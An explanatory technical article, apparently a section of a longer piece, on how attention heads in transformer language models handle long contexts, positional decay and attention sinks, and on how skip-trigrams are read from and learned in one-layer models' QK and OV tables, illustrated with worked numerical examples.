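The required score grows with the logarithm of the length, so one remedy is to multiply every score by a factor that grows the same way. To test whether a model would learn such a factor in training, Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, trained a model with 162 million parameters and a separate adjustable factor for each context length from 1 to 1,024. The learned factors closely followed a logarithmic curve. Nakanishi's method therefore multiplies the scores by s ln n, where n is the number of tokens so far and each head learns its own value of s.

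If "keep" has a score of z before scaling and the other n − 1 tokens score 0, its weight becomes

n^(sz) / (n^(sz) + n − 1)

As the text grows, this weight approaches 1 if sz is above 1 and 0 if sz is below 1. With s = 0.43, a value Nakanishi uses as an illustration, "keep" needs a score about 2.3 above the rest, however long the text is.

The models in the main experiments were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. With the scaling, the model could retrieve a seven-digit number from texts about ten times as long, while the standard model failed on all but short texts. However, Nakanishi also changed a setting of the position encoding before this test without retraining, which harmed the standard model even on short texts. The comparison therefore probably overstates the effect of the scaling alone. In the document task, Gollapudi and colleagues used the same scaling and raised accuracy with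 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%, although the right document still received only 1.9% of the attention in the layer they studied.

The scaling factor can also grow too fast. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a simplified model where all tokens are about equally similar, the boundary is a factor proportional to log n. If the factor grows more slowly than that, attention approaches a plain average over the text, and if it grows faster, each token ends up attending only to itself. Other analyses give different rules, from the square root of log n to a power of n in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026).

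In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) trace much of this disagreement to different assumptions about how many tokens score close to the highest. In our example, every competitor scores 0, well below "keep", so the required factor grows as log n. If the scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the highest would rise roughly as the square root of 2 ln n as the text grew, so a factor that grows as the square root of log n would be enough. Real heads differ in this respect, so *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one factor for all heads cannot work well.

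### Why nearby words should count for more

Attending to "keep" equally at every distance would often make predictions worse, even if a head could do it. "Keep" three tokens before "in" is good evidence that "mind" comes next, but "keep" 2,000 tokens earlier almost certainly belongs to another sentence and does little to help predict what follows "in".

In the invented figures used so far, a nearby "keep" saves about 0.43 bits at each "in" that follows it. Suppose a distant "keep" leaves the true probability of "mind" at 0.2%, but the head still raises the model's estimate to 10%. The model then loses about 0.14 bits on average at each such "in", because the head takes probability away from the other words, one of which almost always comes next. If there are more than about three distant cases for every near one, the skip-trigram makes the model's predictions worse overall. In a text of 2,000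 tokens where 2% of the tokens are "in", a single "keep" near the beginning precedes about 40 of them.

Dilution depends on the length of the text, not on the distance between the words, so it does not solve this problem. If the score has no distance term, a "keep" near the start of a 2,000-token text gets the same weight as a "keep" just before "in". The head needs a way to lower the score of the farther one. Rosenfeld's measurements with distant bigrams suggest that lowering it is worthwhile, since a word five to ten places back carried far less information than the adjacent word.

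### How position enters the score

The small models of Elhage and colleagues have a vector p_j for each position j, called a position embedding, which the model adds to the token embedding when it computes queries and keys. Leaving out the division by 8, the score becomes a sum of four terms:

(W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)·(W_K p_j) + (W_Q p_i)·(W_K x_j) + (W_Q p_i)·(W_K p_j)

The first term is the entry s(B,A) of the QK table. The second lets the current token attend more to a particular place in the text, such as the beginning. The third lets a source token's score vary with the current position. The last depends only on the two positions, so it can raise the scores of nearby tokens by the same amount for every pair of words.

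A second design, ALiBi, lowers each token's score in proportion to its distance. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) writes this penalty as −(i − j)m, where m is a fixed slope. Suppose m is 0.01 and "keep" scores 6 before the penalty, while all other tokens score 0. The exponentials of the other tokens' scores then add up to at most about 100, however long the text is, because distant tokens contribute almost nothing. "Keep" gets a weight of about 0.80 at a distance of 3 tokens, about 0.17 at 300, and practically zero at 3,000. The penalty prevents distant tokens from diluting the weight on a nearby "keep", but it also makes a very distant "keep" useless.

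Most current language models use rotary embeddings, often called RoPE. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane, which it rotates by an angle proportional to the token's position. When it takes the dot product, only the difference between the two angles matters, so the score depends on the distance m = i − j:

score = Σ_n r_n cos(m ω_n + φ_n)

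The two tokens determine the size r_n and starting angle φ_n of each pair's contribution, and ω_n is the speed at which pair n rotates. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) gives the usual setting, in which the speeds range from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. In a head whose vectors have 64 numbers, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, and the slowest takes about 47,000 tokens.

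A rotary head's scores can therefore depend heavily on distance or hardly at all. If the slowest pair contributes 10 to the score at distance 0, it still contributes about 9.2 at distance 3,000. The fastest pair, starting from the same 10, contributes −9.9 at distance 3. A skip-trigram that works at any distance has to rely on the slow pairs, which leaves much of the query and key unused. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) raises the same concern about long-distance retrieval.

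When a score combines many pairs, they drift out of phase as the distance grows, and the total tends to fall. *Beyond Real* (2025) derives this average decline and adds that a key similar to the query keeps a higher score than an unrelated one at every distance. Even a modest decline in the score produces a steep decline in attention, because the softmax takes exponentials. If the score falls by 0.01 per token, the weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 100 tokens. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) reports that in trained models, apart from the sink tokens at the start, scores fall roughly linearly with distance or more slowly, and weights fall exponentially or faster. A strong match in a particular head can still stand out from this general trend.

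### Heads that attend mainly by position

In some heads, attention depends more on position than on the words. Elhage and colleagues found that their one-layer models tend to have a few heads that attend much more to tokens at certain distances, and they show one that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

It is not obvious how a one-layer model can do this, because a position embedding marks an absolute place in the text, such as the 57th token, and "the token before this one" is a relative place. Elhage and colleagues explain it for position embeddings made of sine waves, which a designer can fix in advance or a model can learn. Suppose that p_j contains the pair (cos ωj, sin ωj). Moving d places back in the text then amounts to rotating this pair by the angle ωd, and a matrix can perform a rotation. If W_Q and W_K together include that rotation, the position term of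 the score is proportional to

cos(ω(i − d − j))

This score is highest at j = i − d, exactly d places before the current token. For d = 1, ω = 1 and a maximum of 10, the previous token scores 10 and its neighbours score about 5.4, so each neighbour gets about a hundredth of the previous token's weight. A single wave is not enough because it repeats, and the token seven places back scores 9.6, nearly as much as the previous token. Adding waves of other speeds removes these false peaks, because the waves all peak together only at the right distance. With rotary embeddings the construction is simpler, because the score already depends on relative distance.

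If a head always attends to the previous token, the token just before B changes the logit of C by the same amount whatever B is. The head then matches the distant-word term of Simons, Ney and Martin exactly.

### Where attention rests when nothing matches

Neel Nanda, a co-author of Elhage's paper, suggests that one-layer models also learn intermediate cases, which he calls skip-trigrams with positional decay. The score of "keep" would combine a strong match with "in" and a penalty that grows with distance. He considers this almost unavoidable for phrases like "keep in mind", though he gives no measurements. He adds that the head would need to give the start marker a high score. Otherwise, when no skip-trigram applied, the nearest tokens would get the highest scores because of the decay.

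The start marker is usually the most distant token, so the decay must not apply to it. Position embeddings make this easy, because the head can give the first position its own high score. But a linear penalty of 0.01 per token would lower the marker's score by 20 at a distance of 2,000 tokens.

Heads much like this exist in large models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe one in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. Among the tokens they compared, the start marker had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head has very little effect except after an apostrophe.

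Such attention sinks are common. Barbero and colleagues found that, in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads giving the first token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many more at greater lengths. When they trained a model with a start marker always in first position and then removed the marker, the sink disappeared and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as the sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first position suits this role because every later token can attend to it and it can attend only to itself.

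Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep a deep model from blending its tokens together over many layers. That can't explain sinks in a one-layer model, but *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a reason that can. In its task, a model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero at every other token. The paper proves that a single-layer model can bring its error close to zero only if it puts nearly all its attention on the start marker wherever there is no trigger. In experiments, replacing the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1 removed the sink without reducing accuracy. This is strong evidence that the sum-to-1 rule causes the sink in this task. A head in a language model does not have to output exactly zero, so its sink can be weaker.

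A sink also makes a skip-trigram's effect depend less on the length of the text. Suppose the start marker scores 10 and "keep" scores 11.4 after "in", while all other tokens score 0. "Keep" then gets a weight of 0.80 against six other tokens and 0.76 against 6,000, because the start marker outweighs all the other tokens together. This works only if "keep" outscores the sink. Gollapudi and colleagues added a learned sink to their document model without otherwise changing how scores grow with length, and the model's accuracy with 10,000 documents rose only from 0.2% to 2.5%.

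## Which skip-trigrams trained one-layer models contain

The tables s(B,A) and o(A,C) depend only on a model's weights, so researchers can look for its skip-trigrams without running it on any text. Elhage and colleagues did this for several trained one-layer attention-only models by multiplying out both tables for every head and searching for large entries. Much of what they found was copying, in which an earlier word becomes more likely to occur again. The rest ranged from English phrases to the syntax of programming languages.

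### One source token at a time

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so the 24 tables in a model with 12 heads have 60 billion. Any three tokens can form a skip-trigram, so there are far more possible skip-trigrams, about 1.25 × 10¹⁴.

A head stores much less than this. Each of its tables comes from two matrices, plus the embeddings and unembeddings, which all heads share. The two matrices together hold about 98,000 weights, or about one for every 25,000 table entries. Each table's rank is also limited, and *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) notes that the limits for the two tables can differ, because a head's values need not have the same length as its queries and keys. With so few weights, training cannot set each entry separately, so many entries are by-products of weights that improve predictions for other tokens.

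To find skip-trigrams, Elhage and colleagues pick one source token A, then list the destination tokens B with the highest scores s(B,A) and, separately, the output tokens C with the highest values of o(A,C). The two lists draw on only 100,000 entries, although A could be part of 2.5 billion skip-trigrams. Separate lists are enough because A raises the same output tokens, in the same order, whatever the destination token is.

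*Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a reader's notes on the paper, explains one of the paper's examples. For the source token "perfect", the top destination tokens are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides". The source token raises the logit of "perfect" itself most, followed by "super", "absolute" and "pure". The four destination tokens and four output tokens combine into 16 skip-trigrams, such as perfect … looks → perfect and perfect … is → super. After "The weather was perfect and the garden looks", the head would raise the logit of "perfect" most and that of "super" somewhat less.

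Elhage and colleagues chose the source tokens in their paper for their interesting behaviour, but they also published long listings for several models without selecting tokens this way. Schoeninger, in notes for a reading group at the company Oxen.ai, gives the formula that ranks the source tokens in one of these listings. It multiplies a token's largest QK entry by its largest OV entry and by the token's frequency raised to the power 0.1, so a token that is a thousand times more common than another with the same QK and OV entries scores only twice as high. Among the listing's 12 heads, Schoeninger noticed one with many commas and joining words such as "and", another with many verbs and prepositions, and a third with many capital letters and numbers. This is only an impression, but it suggests that heads specialise to some degree.

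### Copying words to places where they fit

According to Elhage and colleagues, most heads in their one-layer models use an enormous share of their capacity for copying. In the OV table of such a head, o(A,A) is large, so attending to a token raises that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. In the QK table, s(B,A) is high where A could plausibly come right after B, much as in a bigram table. Together, the tables make a word more likely if it has already occurred and fits after the current word.

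Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* illustrates this with the text "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". When the current token is "Doctor", the head attends to common names, and attending to "Smith" raises the logit of "Smith" as the next token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct path gives "Smith" a probability of 1% after "Doctor". If "Smith" gets an attention weight of 0.5 and o(Smith, Smith) is 6, its logit rises by 3 and its probability rises to about 17%. In a text about Doctor Jones, the same head would raise the logit of "Jones" instead.

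A single skip-trigram such as keep … in → mind helps with only one phrase, so it barely lowers the average loss. A copying head can help with thousands of names and other words, which is probably why copying takes up so much of these models. Words also repeat often, as the guessing game at IBM suggested.

Copying fails when the name is invented, such as Quanta's "Gigamuru". The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, would split it into several familiar pieces. These pieces have entries in both tables, but nothing in training would have given them high scores for following "Doctor".

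The head can also copy a word that often follows the current word but doesn't fit the sentence. In an example from *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, someone is "computing the weather in his head" and expects a lot of cloud cover. "Computing" appears earlier in the text and often follows "cloud", so after "cloud" a copying head would raise the probability of "computing", although the right word is "cover". Other heads or the direct path may compensate for this.

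### Words that the tokenizer splits

A tokenizer usually attaches the space before a word to the word, so it may have a single token for " Ralph" with a space but split "Ralph" without a space into "R" and "alph". The version without a space is rare. It occurs, for instance, at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark.

Elhage and colleagues found skip-trigrams that handle this case, and some heads that partly specialise in it. When the current token is "R", the head attends to an earlier " Ralph", which raises the logit of "alph". In the tables, s(R, Ralph) and o(Ralph, alph) are both high. This is still copying, although the output token differs from the source token. It also resembles an induction head in a deeper model, which uses another head's output to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here a single head gets the same result because "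 Ralph" contains both pieces of the name.

### Markup, code and associations

Other skip-trigrams reflect the mixture of text in the training data. The table shows a selection from Elhage and colleagues, including several that Schoeninger lists.

| Source token | Destination token | Output token | Where the pattern occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| lambda | dollar sign with backslash | lambda | Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
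| nbsp | closing angle bracket with ampersand | nbsp | Non-breaking spaces in HTML, the language of web pages |
| tbody | opening angle bracket | td | Tables in HTML |
| open | comma | rb, wb, r or w | Opening a file in the programming language Python |
| new line with two tabs | new line with one tab | else, elif or except | The end of an indented block in Python |
| Back | and | forth | Common English phrase |
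| Past | and | present | Common English phrase |
| Israel | K | nes | "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament |

The first two rows also show copying. A document that uses the Greek letter lambda in one formula will probably use it in another, and the backslash marks where a symbol's name can go.

Several of these patterns depend on how the tokenizer divides the text. It merges a line break and the tabs after it into one token, so a single token shows how far a line is indented. In Python, a line with fewer tabs than the one before it closes a block, and "else", "elif" or "except" can come next. A head can represent this as an association between two tokens, without counting tabs. The tokenizer also keeps a backslash separate from the letters after it, so the model has to predict the name of a LaTeX command as its own token.

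Readers may need outside knowledge to recognise a pattern. For example, Israel … K → nes looks like noise to anyone who has not heard of the Knesset. The head supplies only "nes", and the model predicts the rest of the word in a separate step. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing a puzzling skip-trigram into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions.

### Measuring how much a head copies

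Inspecting lists of tokens is slow, and people can easily see the patterns they hope to find. Elhage and colleagues therefore chose a measure based on eigenvalues to test whether a head's OV table mainly copies. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M simply multiplies by a number λ, so that Mv = λv. The number λ is called the eigenvalue, and if it is negative, M reverses the direction of v.

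When M is an OV table, v is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive λ means attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. The weights in v can have both signs. For example, they could be positive for plural words and negative for singular ones. If λ is positive, attending to plural words then raises the logits of plural words and lowers those of singular words, and attending to singular words does the reverse.

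The table below illustrates this with a vocabulary of just "tea" and "coffee". Each row describes an invented head and shows how much each logit changes when the head gives one word a weight of 1.

| Head | Effect of "tea" on "tea" | Effect of "tea" on "coffee" | Effect of "coffee" on "tea" | Effect of "coffee" on "coffee" | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 and 2 |
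| Swaps | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 and −2 |
| Favours "coffee" | −1 | 2 | −3 | 4 | 2 and 1 |

In the copying head, each word raises its own score more than the other word's, and both eigenvalues are positive. The swapping head has a negative eigenvalue because "tea" and "coffee" each raise the other's score more than their own.

A real OV table is far larger, but its rank is at most 64, so it has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. Researchers can find them without building the table. The product of two matrices has the same nonzero eigenvalues in either order, so they can use the 64 × 64 matrix they get by multiplying W_V W_E by W_U W_O.

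In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common, and many eigenvalues are complex numbers. Elhage and colleagues saw much the same distribution in the OV tables of models with random initial weights. After training, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied to a significant degree, which matched their inspection of the tables.

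Positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies. The head that favours "coffee" has two positive eigenvalues, yet "tea" lowers its own logit and raises the logit of "coffee". This can happen when the eigenvectors are not at right angles, and here they are nearly parallel. Elhage and colleagues say that a matrix with positive eigenvalues copies "on average", and they treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying because so many would be unlikely by chance.

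They also tried more direct measures. The diagonal of the OV table, which holds each token's effect on its own logit, had mostly positive entries. They also measured how often a randomly chosen token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures agreed with the eigenvalues, but they aren't fully independent evidence, because the eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal. In the example above, both sums are 6 for the copying head, 2 for the swapping head and 3 for the head that favours "coffee".

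The count of 10 comes from a single small model and depends on how copying is defined. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often found heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. A broad definition of copying could include these heads. The eigenvalues also describe only the OV table, so they can't show whether the head attends to words worth copying.

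### OV tables in larger models

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) applied the same analysis to six much larger language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They computed an OV table for every head and tested each head for 20 relations between words, such as a country and its capital, a word and its antonym, or a word and itself.

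A head's score for a relation is the share of word pairs for which the second word is among the output tokens that the first word raises most. For copying in the models with smaller vocabularies, a word had to raise itself more than any other token. For most other relations, the second word only had to be in the top ten. Elhelo and Geva classed a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%.

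Such a table may not describe a head in a deep model, because the vector that reaches the head is no longer a plain token embedding. Elhelo and Geva therefore compared the scores with what the heads produced on short texts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.73 for copying in general, 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals. It was much lower for some relations, including the one between a word and its last letter (0.36).

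They also switched off the heads with the highest scores for a relation. In one of these tests, accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to zero, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy at copying names fell from 100% to 24%. These tests are better evidence than the tables alone because they link the table entries to what the model does.

However, the method finds only half of a skip-trigram, the effect of a source token on the output tokens. It does not examine the QK table, which determines when the head attends to that source token. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* applies both QK and OV tables to Google's Gemma 2 2B, using features instead of tokens, and reports that the OV tables were generally easier to interpret.

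### Why a large entry may mislead

Ranking destination tokens by their score for "keep" compares entries from different rows of the QK table, which have no common scale. Suppose "keep" scores 6 when the destination is "in" and 4 when it is "at", while each of the six other tokens in the text scores 5 for "in" and 0 for "at". The ranking puts "in" first, but "keep" gets an attention weight of only 0.31 from "in" and 0.90 from "at". The formula that ranks source tokens has the same problem because it uses the largest QK entry.

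Another problem is that a pair of tokens can have a large entry but never occur together in real text. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* raises this concern about tables of features, but it also applies to tokens. If two tokens never share a text, their entry does not directly affect the training loss. It could be large only because a head's 64 dimensions force unrelated tokens to share weights. Wang similarly distinguishes the channels that a model's weights permit from the traffic that actual texts send through them.

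The result also depends on what "largest" means. Elhelo and Geva object that tokens with long embedding vectors tend to produce large OV entries, and that the top entries may all come from a handful of source tokens. They instead selected the source tokens whose embeddings a head lengthens most in proportion to their original length, and then took the top output tokens for each. In GPT-2 XL, on average only 1% of the pairs selected by either method were selected by both. The concern about long embeddings is smaller for the one-layer models, because Elhage and colleagues normalise the embeddings before computing the tables. But a list of top entries could still represent a few unusual tokens better than it represents the head as a whole.

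A small entry can mislead too, because another head may already produce the same effect. Some large entries belong to skip-trigrams that make predictions worse, such as keep … in → bay, and the tables do not show which ones these are.

### Whether such a model is "fully understood"

Elhage and colleagues say that whether we understand one-layer models depends on what we mean by understanding. They compare their knowledge of such a model to knowing the weights of a giant linear regression or how to query a large database. In their view, no mystery remains about the algorithm, and every parameter has a meaning in terms of tokens. But they add that the tables contain far too much for anyone to keep in mind without further work on summarising them.

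Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that it gives "a very nice characterization" of the very simple case. Others dispute that the tables can be read as a list of independent skip-trigrams, because source tokens compete for attention. Elhage and colleagues hoped that decomposing the matrices would reduce them to a manageable size, but had not settled on a method.

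## How training produces skip-trigrams, and how many a head can hold

Before training, a head's QK and OV tables hold small random numbers and no useful skip-trigrams. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In a one-layer attention-only model, two short formulas give the direction and size of the change in each table entry. They also explain why a head learns how "keep" should affect the prediction of "mind" before it learns to attend to "keep".

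### What one training step changes

Suppose the current token is B and the next token in the training text is Y. The loss at this position is −log p(Y). Let e(C) be the model's error on token C, which is 1 − p(C) if C is Y and −p(C) otherwise. A small increase in the logit of C lowers the loss in proportion to e(C), so training raises the logit of Y and lowers all the others.

The head adds a(A) × o(A,C) to the logit of C, where a(A) is the attention weight on source token A. A training step therefore changes the OV entry by

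Δo(A,C) = η a(A) e(C)

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps. A token that gets no attention learns nothing, and a token with a weight of 0.5 learns five times as fast as one with a weight of 0.1.

Scores take one more step, because raising the score of one token takes weight away from the others. If the score of A rises slightly, the logit of C changes in proportion to a(A) × [o(A,C) − ō(C)], where ō(C) is the attention-weighted average of the OV entries for C over all tokens in the text. Multiplying by the error and adding up over all C gives

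Δs(B,A) = η a(A) [g(A) − ḡ], with g(A) = o(A,Y) − Σ_C p(C) o(A,C)

Here g(A) measures how much the output of A favours the correct token over the tokens that the model currently predicts, and ḡ is the attention-weighted average of g over the text. The score of A rises if g(A) is greater than ḡ. The changes to the scores at one position always add up to zero.

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) derives essentially the same two rules for a one-layer transformer, with an extra normalisation step and without the direct path. It also treats the table entries as independent numbers. In a real head the entries share weights, so a training step that raises o(keep, mind) also changes other entries.

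If every OV entry is zero, g is zero for every token, so the scores do not change. The OV entries can still change, because even spread-out attention gives every token some weight.

### Why bigrams come first

The direct path learns by a simpler rule, Δb(B,C) = η e(C), with no attention weight to reduce the step. In the invented figures used so far, "keep" comes before one in every hundred occurrences of "in". Over those hundred occurrences, the row b(in, ·) gets a hundred full-sized updates, while the row o(keep, ·) gets only one, a seventh of that size if attention is still spread evenly over seven tokens. With attention spread evenly over 700 tokens, that update would be one seven-hundredth of full size.

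Once the direct path matches the bigram frequencies, the average error after "in" is zero for every next token. But when "keep" came earlier, the model gives "mind" a probability of 0.2% and the true figure is 10%, so the average error is +0.098. Without "keep", the true figure is about 0.1% and the average error is −0.001. If a word such as "the" is equally common in both kinds of text, the rare large increases in o(the, mind) cancel the frequent small decreases. o(keep, mind) gets only the increases, so it grows.

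### Following "keep … in → mind" through training

Take the seven tokens of "She will keep all the points in" again, with no start marker, and let all scores and OV entries start at zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the direct path and every OV entry except o(keep, mind) fixed, and average each step over texts in which "mind" comes next 10% of the time. Write o for o(keep, mind) and s for the lead of "keep" over the other six tokens in attention score. Dividing one update rule by the other and integrating gives

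exp(s) − 1 + 6s = 3.5 o²

For small values this is close to s = o²/2. An OV entry of 0.1 therefore goes with a score lead of only 0.005.

| o(keep, mind) | Score lead of "keep" | Attention weight on "keep" | Rise in the logit of "mind" | Probability of "mind" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.20% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.22% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.46 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
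| 3 | 2.77 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 3.57 | 0.86 | 3.4 | 5.8% |
| 4.5 | 3.88 | 0.89 | 4.0 | 9.9% |

The association forms first and attention sharpens afterwards. Each then speeds up the other, because a larger OV entry increases the gradient on the attention score, and a larger attention weight increases the gradient on the OV entry. The OV entry takes nearly twice as long to grow from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 2, and more than three times as long as from 2 to 3. Growth stops when the probability of "mind" reaches 10% and the average error is zero.

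Training also has to teach the head when not to attend to "keep". The word "mind" hardly ever follows "of", so a head that makes "mind" more likely there makes the error on "mind" negative. The rules then lower both o(keep, mind) and s(of, keep). The OV entry o(keep, mind) rises again at the next "keep … in mind", but s(of, keep) can continue to fall because it is in a different row of the QK table from s(in, keep).

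This is how plain gradient descent behaves when it starts from zero. Many language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Even a tiny gradient can therefore produce a sizeable step, so attention scores in a real model may move earlier than in the table.

### Two theories of how attention sharpens

Tian and colleagues study which source tokens gain attention when many compete for it. They prove that a token gains attention if it occurs before only one particular next token, and that a common token, which occurs before several different next tokens, loses it. The simple form of the result for common tokens covers the case of only one such token, and the case of several needs further conditions. Among the tokens that gain attention, those that occur most often with their next token gain the most. This fits the factor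 a(A) in the update rules, because a word that appears more often in a text starts with a larger share of the attention.

The sharpening then slows almost to a halt, which is called snapping. This happens after roughly 2K ln M / η steps, where K is the number of possible next tokens, M is the vocabulary size and η is the learning rate for the output table. With K = 10, M = 1,000 and η = 0.5, that is about 280 steps.

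They tested this on a synthetic language of 30 tokens, with two classes of 128-token texts. Ten tokens occurred in both classes, and each class had ten more of its own. With equal learning rates for the two tables, attention concentrated on the most frequent of the class's own tokens. With a learning rate ten times higher for the output table, training converged faster but attention stayed more spread out. The same happens in the "keep" example. If o(keep, mind) learns ten times as fast as the score, it ends at about 7.3 with an attention weight of only 0.55, because the output table removes the error before attention has had time to sharpen. Tian and colleagues also trained one-layer and three-layer transformers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and saw first-layer attention become sparse and then freeze.

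The proof's assumptions differ greatly from ordinary text, though. It assumes that there is no position information, that the texts are infinitely long, that the output table learns much faster than the attention scores, and that each next token always follows the same current token. Real text also has few tokens that occur before only one next word. "Keep" comes before "in mind", "in touch" and much else, so by the proof's definition it is a common token. The update rules still apply to it, since they depend on how much better than average its output is, but the theorem does little to predict what happens to it.

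Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, isolate the other half of the process by training only the attention scores. They fix the output side so that attending to a token supports that token and no other, which makes the head a perfect copying head, like the one that predicts "Smith" after "Doctor". For each current token, they draw a graph with an arrow from the correct next token to every other token in the text. If "Smith" often follows "Doctor" in texts that also contain "went", and "went" never follows "Doctor", then "Smith" has strict priority over "went". If texts contain both "Smith" and "Jones", and sometimes one follows "Doctor" and sometimes the other, the arrows form a loop and the two names have equal priority.

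Gradient descent provably increases the score gap between priority levels without limit, so all attention eventually goes to the highest level present. Tokens on the same level share the attention in fixed proportions. In 100 random trials with a vocabulary of 6 and six training texts of four tokens, after 4,000 steps the direction of the learned weights had an average correlation of 0.987 with the predicted direction.

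In Li and colleagues' analysis attention sharpens completely, whereas in Tian and colleagues' the sharpening nearly stops. The difference is probably because Li and colleagues fix the output side, which leaves sharper attention as the only way to reduce the error. Neither result describes keep … in → mind very well. Li and colleagues' result excludes it, because they assume that the correct next token already occurs in the text. They also need an embedding with at least as many numbers as there are tokens in the vocabulary, whereas the small models of Elhage and colleagues have 768 for about 50,000 tokens. When Li and colleagues used a squared loss or a less restricted output side, their experiments often ended in a different solution that was only locally optimal.

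### The order of learning in a language model

Most evidence from real text comes from two-layer models. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained an attention-only model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. To divide training into stages, they measured how freely the weights could vary without changing the loss. They then looked for what the model had learned in each stage.

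| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Bigrams |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier |

At the end of the bigram stage, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats (about 0.4 bits) of the best possible bigram predictions. In the next stage, removing the position embeddings began to make predictions worse, which makes sense because a model needs position to recognise adjacent tokens. Other training runs went through similar stages, but Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that every transformer develops this way.

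This is good evidence that bigrams come first, but weaker evidence about skip-trigrams, because the test for the second stage used only sequences of adjacent tokens. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later paper on the same stages, describes the second stage as learning "multigrams", whose tokens may or may not be adjacent.

The best evidence that gapped patterns belong there comes from Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They replaced the output of each of the 16 heads in such a model with its average and examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. Eleven heads mainly handled multigrams, including "keep … safe", "prevent … from" and "neither … nor". They also measured the complexity of each head, roughly the amount of information needed to specify its weights. In the second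 layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams tended to be more complex, and induction heads were simpler.

Some of this knowledge later moved out of the heads that first learned it. Wang and colleagues used a one-layer model to generate text as a sample of the patterns that one layer can predict. From about step 6,500, the heads' information about this generated text began to fall behind their information about real text. By the end of training, several first-layer heads no longer handled simple multigrams and were supporting second-layer heads on harder patterns such as nested brackets. A head in a two-layer model may therefore learn a skip-trigram early in training and lose it by the end.

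### Why training can pause between stages

In some tasks the loss stays flat for a long time before each new stage. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports this for attention-only models trained on texts that each follow their own random trigram statistics, which the model has to infer from the text itself. The loss paused at the level of single-token frequencies, then at the bigram level, and then reached the trigram solution. Models with a single head never got past the bigram level.

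*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains the pauses in training. In a run with 4-gram statistics, the flat stretches of the loss matched the losses of the best predictors that use one-, two- and three-token patterns. Varre and colleagues prove that these partial solutions are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes. The proof requires that the model's predictions be correct given the last few tokens, and that the effect of changing any weight depend only on those same tokens. The errors caused by ignoring earlier tokens then average out to zero. The proof also covers patterns that use tokens at fixed positions with gaps between them, such as one and three tokens back.

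The condition only partly fits a one-layer model that has learned its bigrams. It holds for the attention scores, which have no effect while the OV entries are zero, but not for o(keep, mind), because raising that entry changes predictions only in texts that contain "keep". Such a model should leave the bigram stage slowly instead of getting stuck. Very small initial values in the head could still delay it. The OV table is a product of matrices, and the gradient for each matrix is proportional to the others, so such a head learns very little at first.

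The theorem concerns a simplified two-layer transformer, in the limit of infinitely long texts and infinitely large weights. It explains why a model that reaches a partial solution stays there for a while, but not why it reaches that solution or how long it stays.

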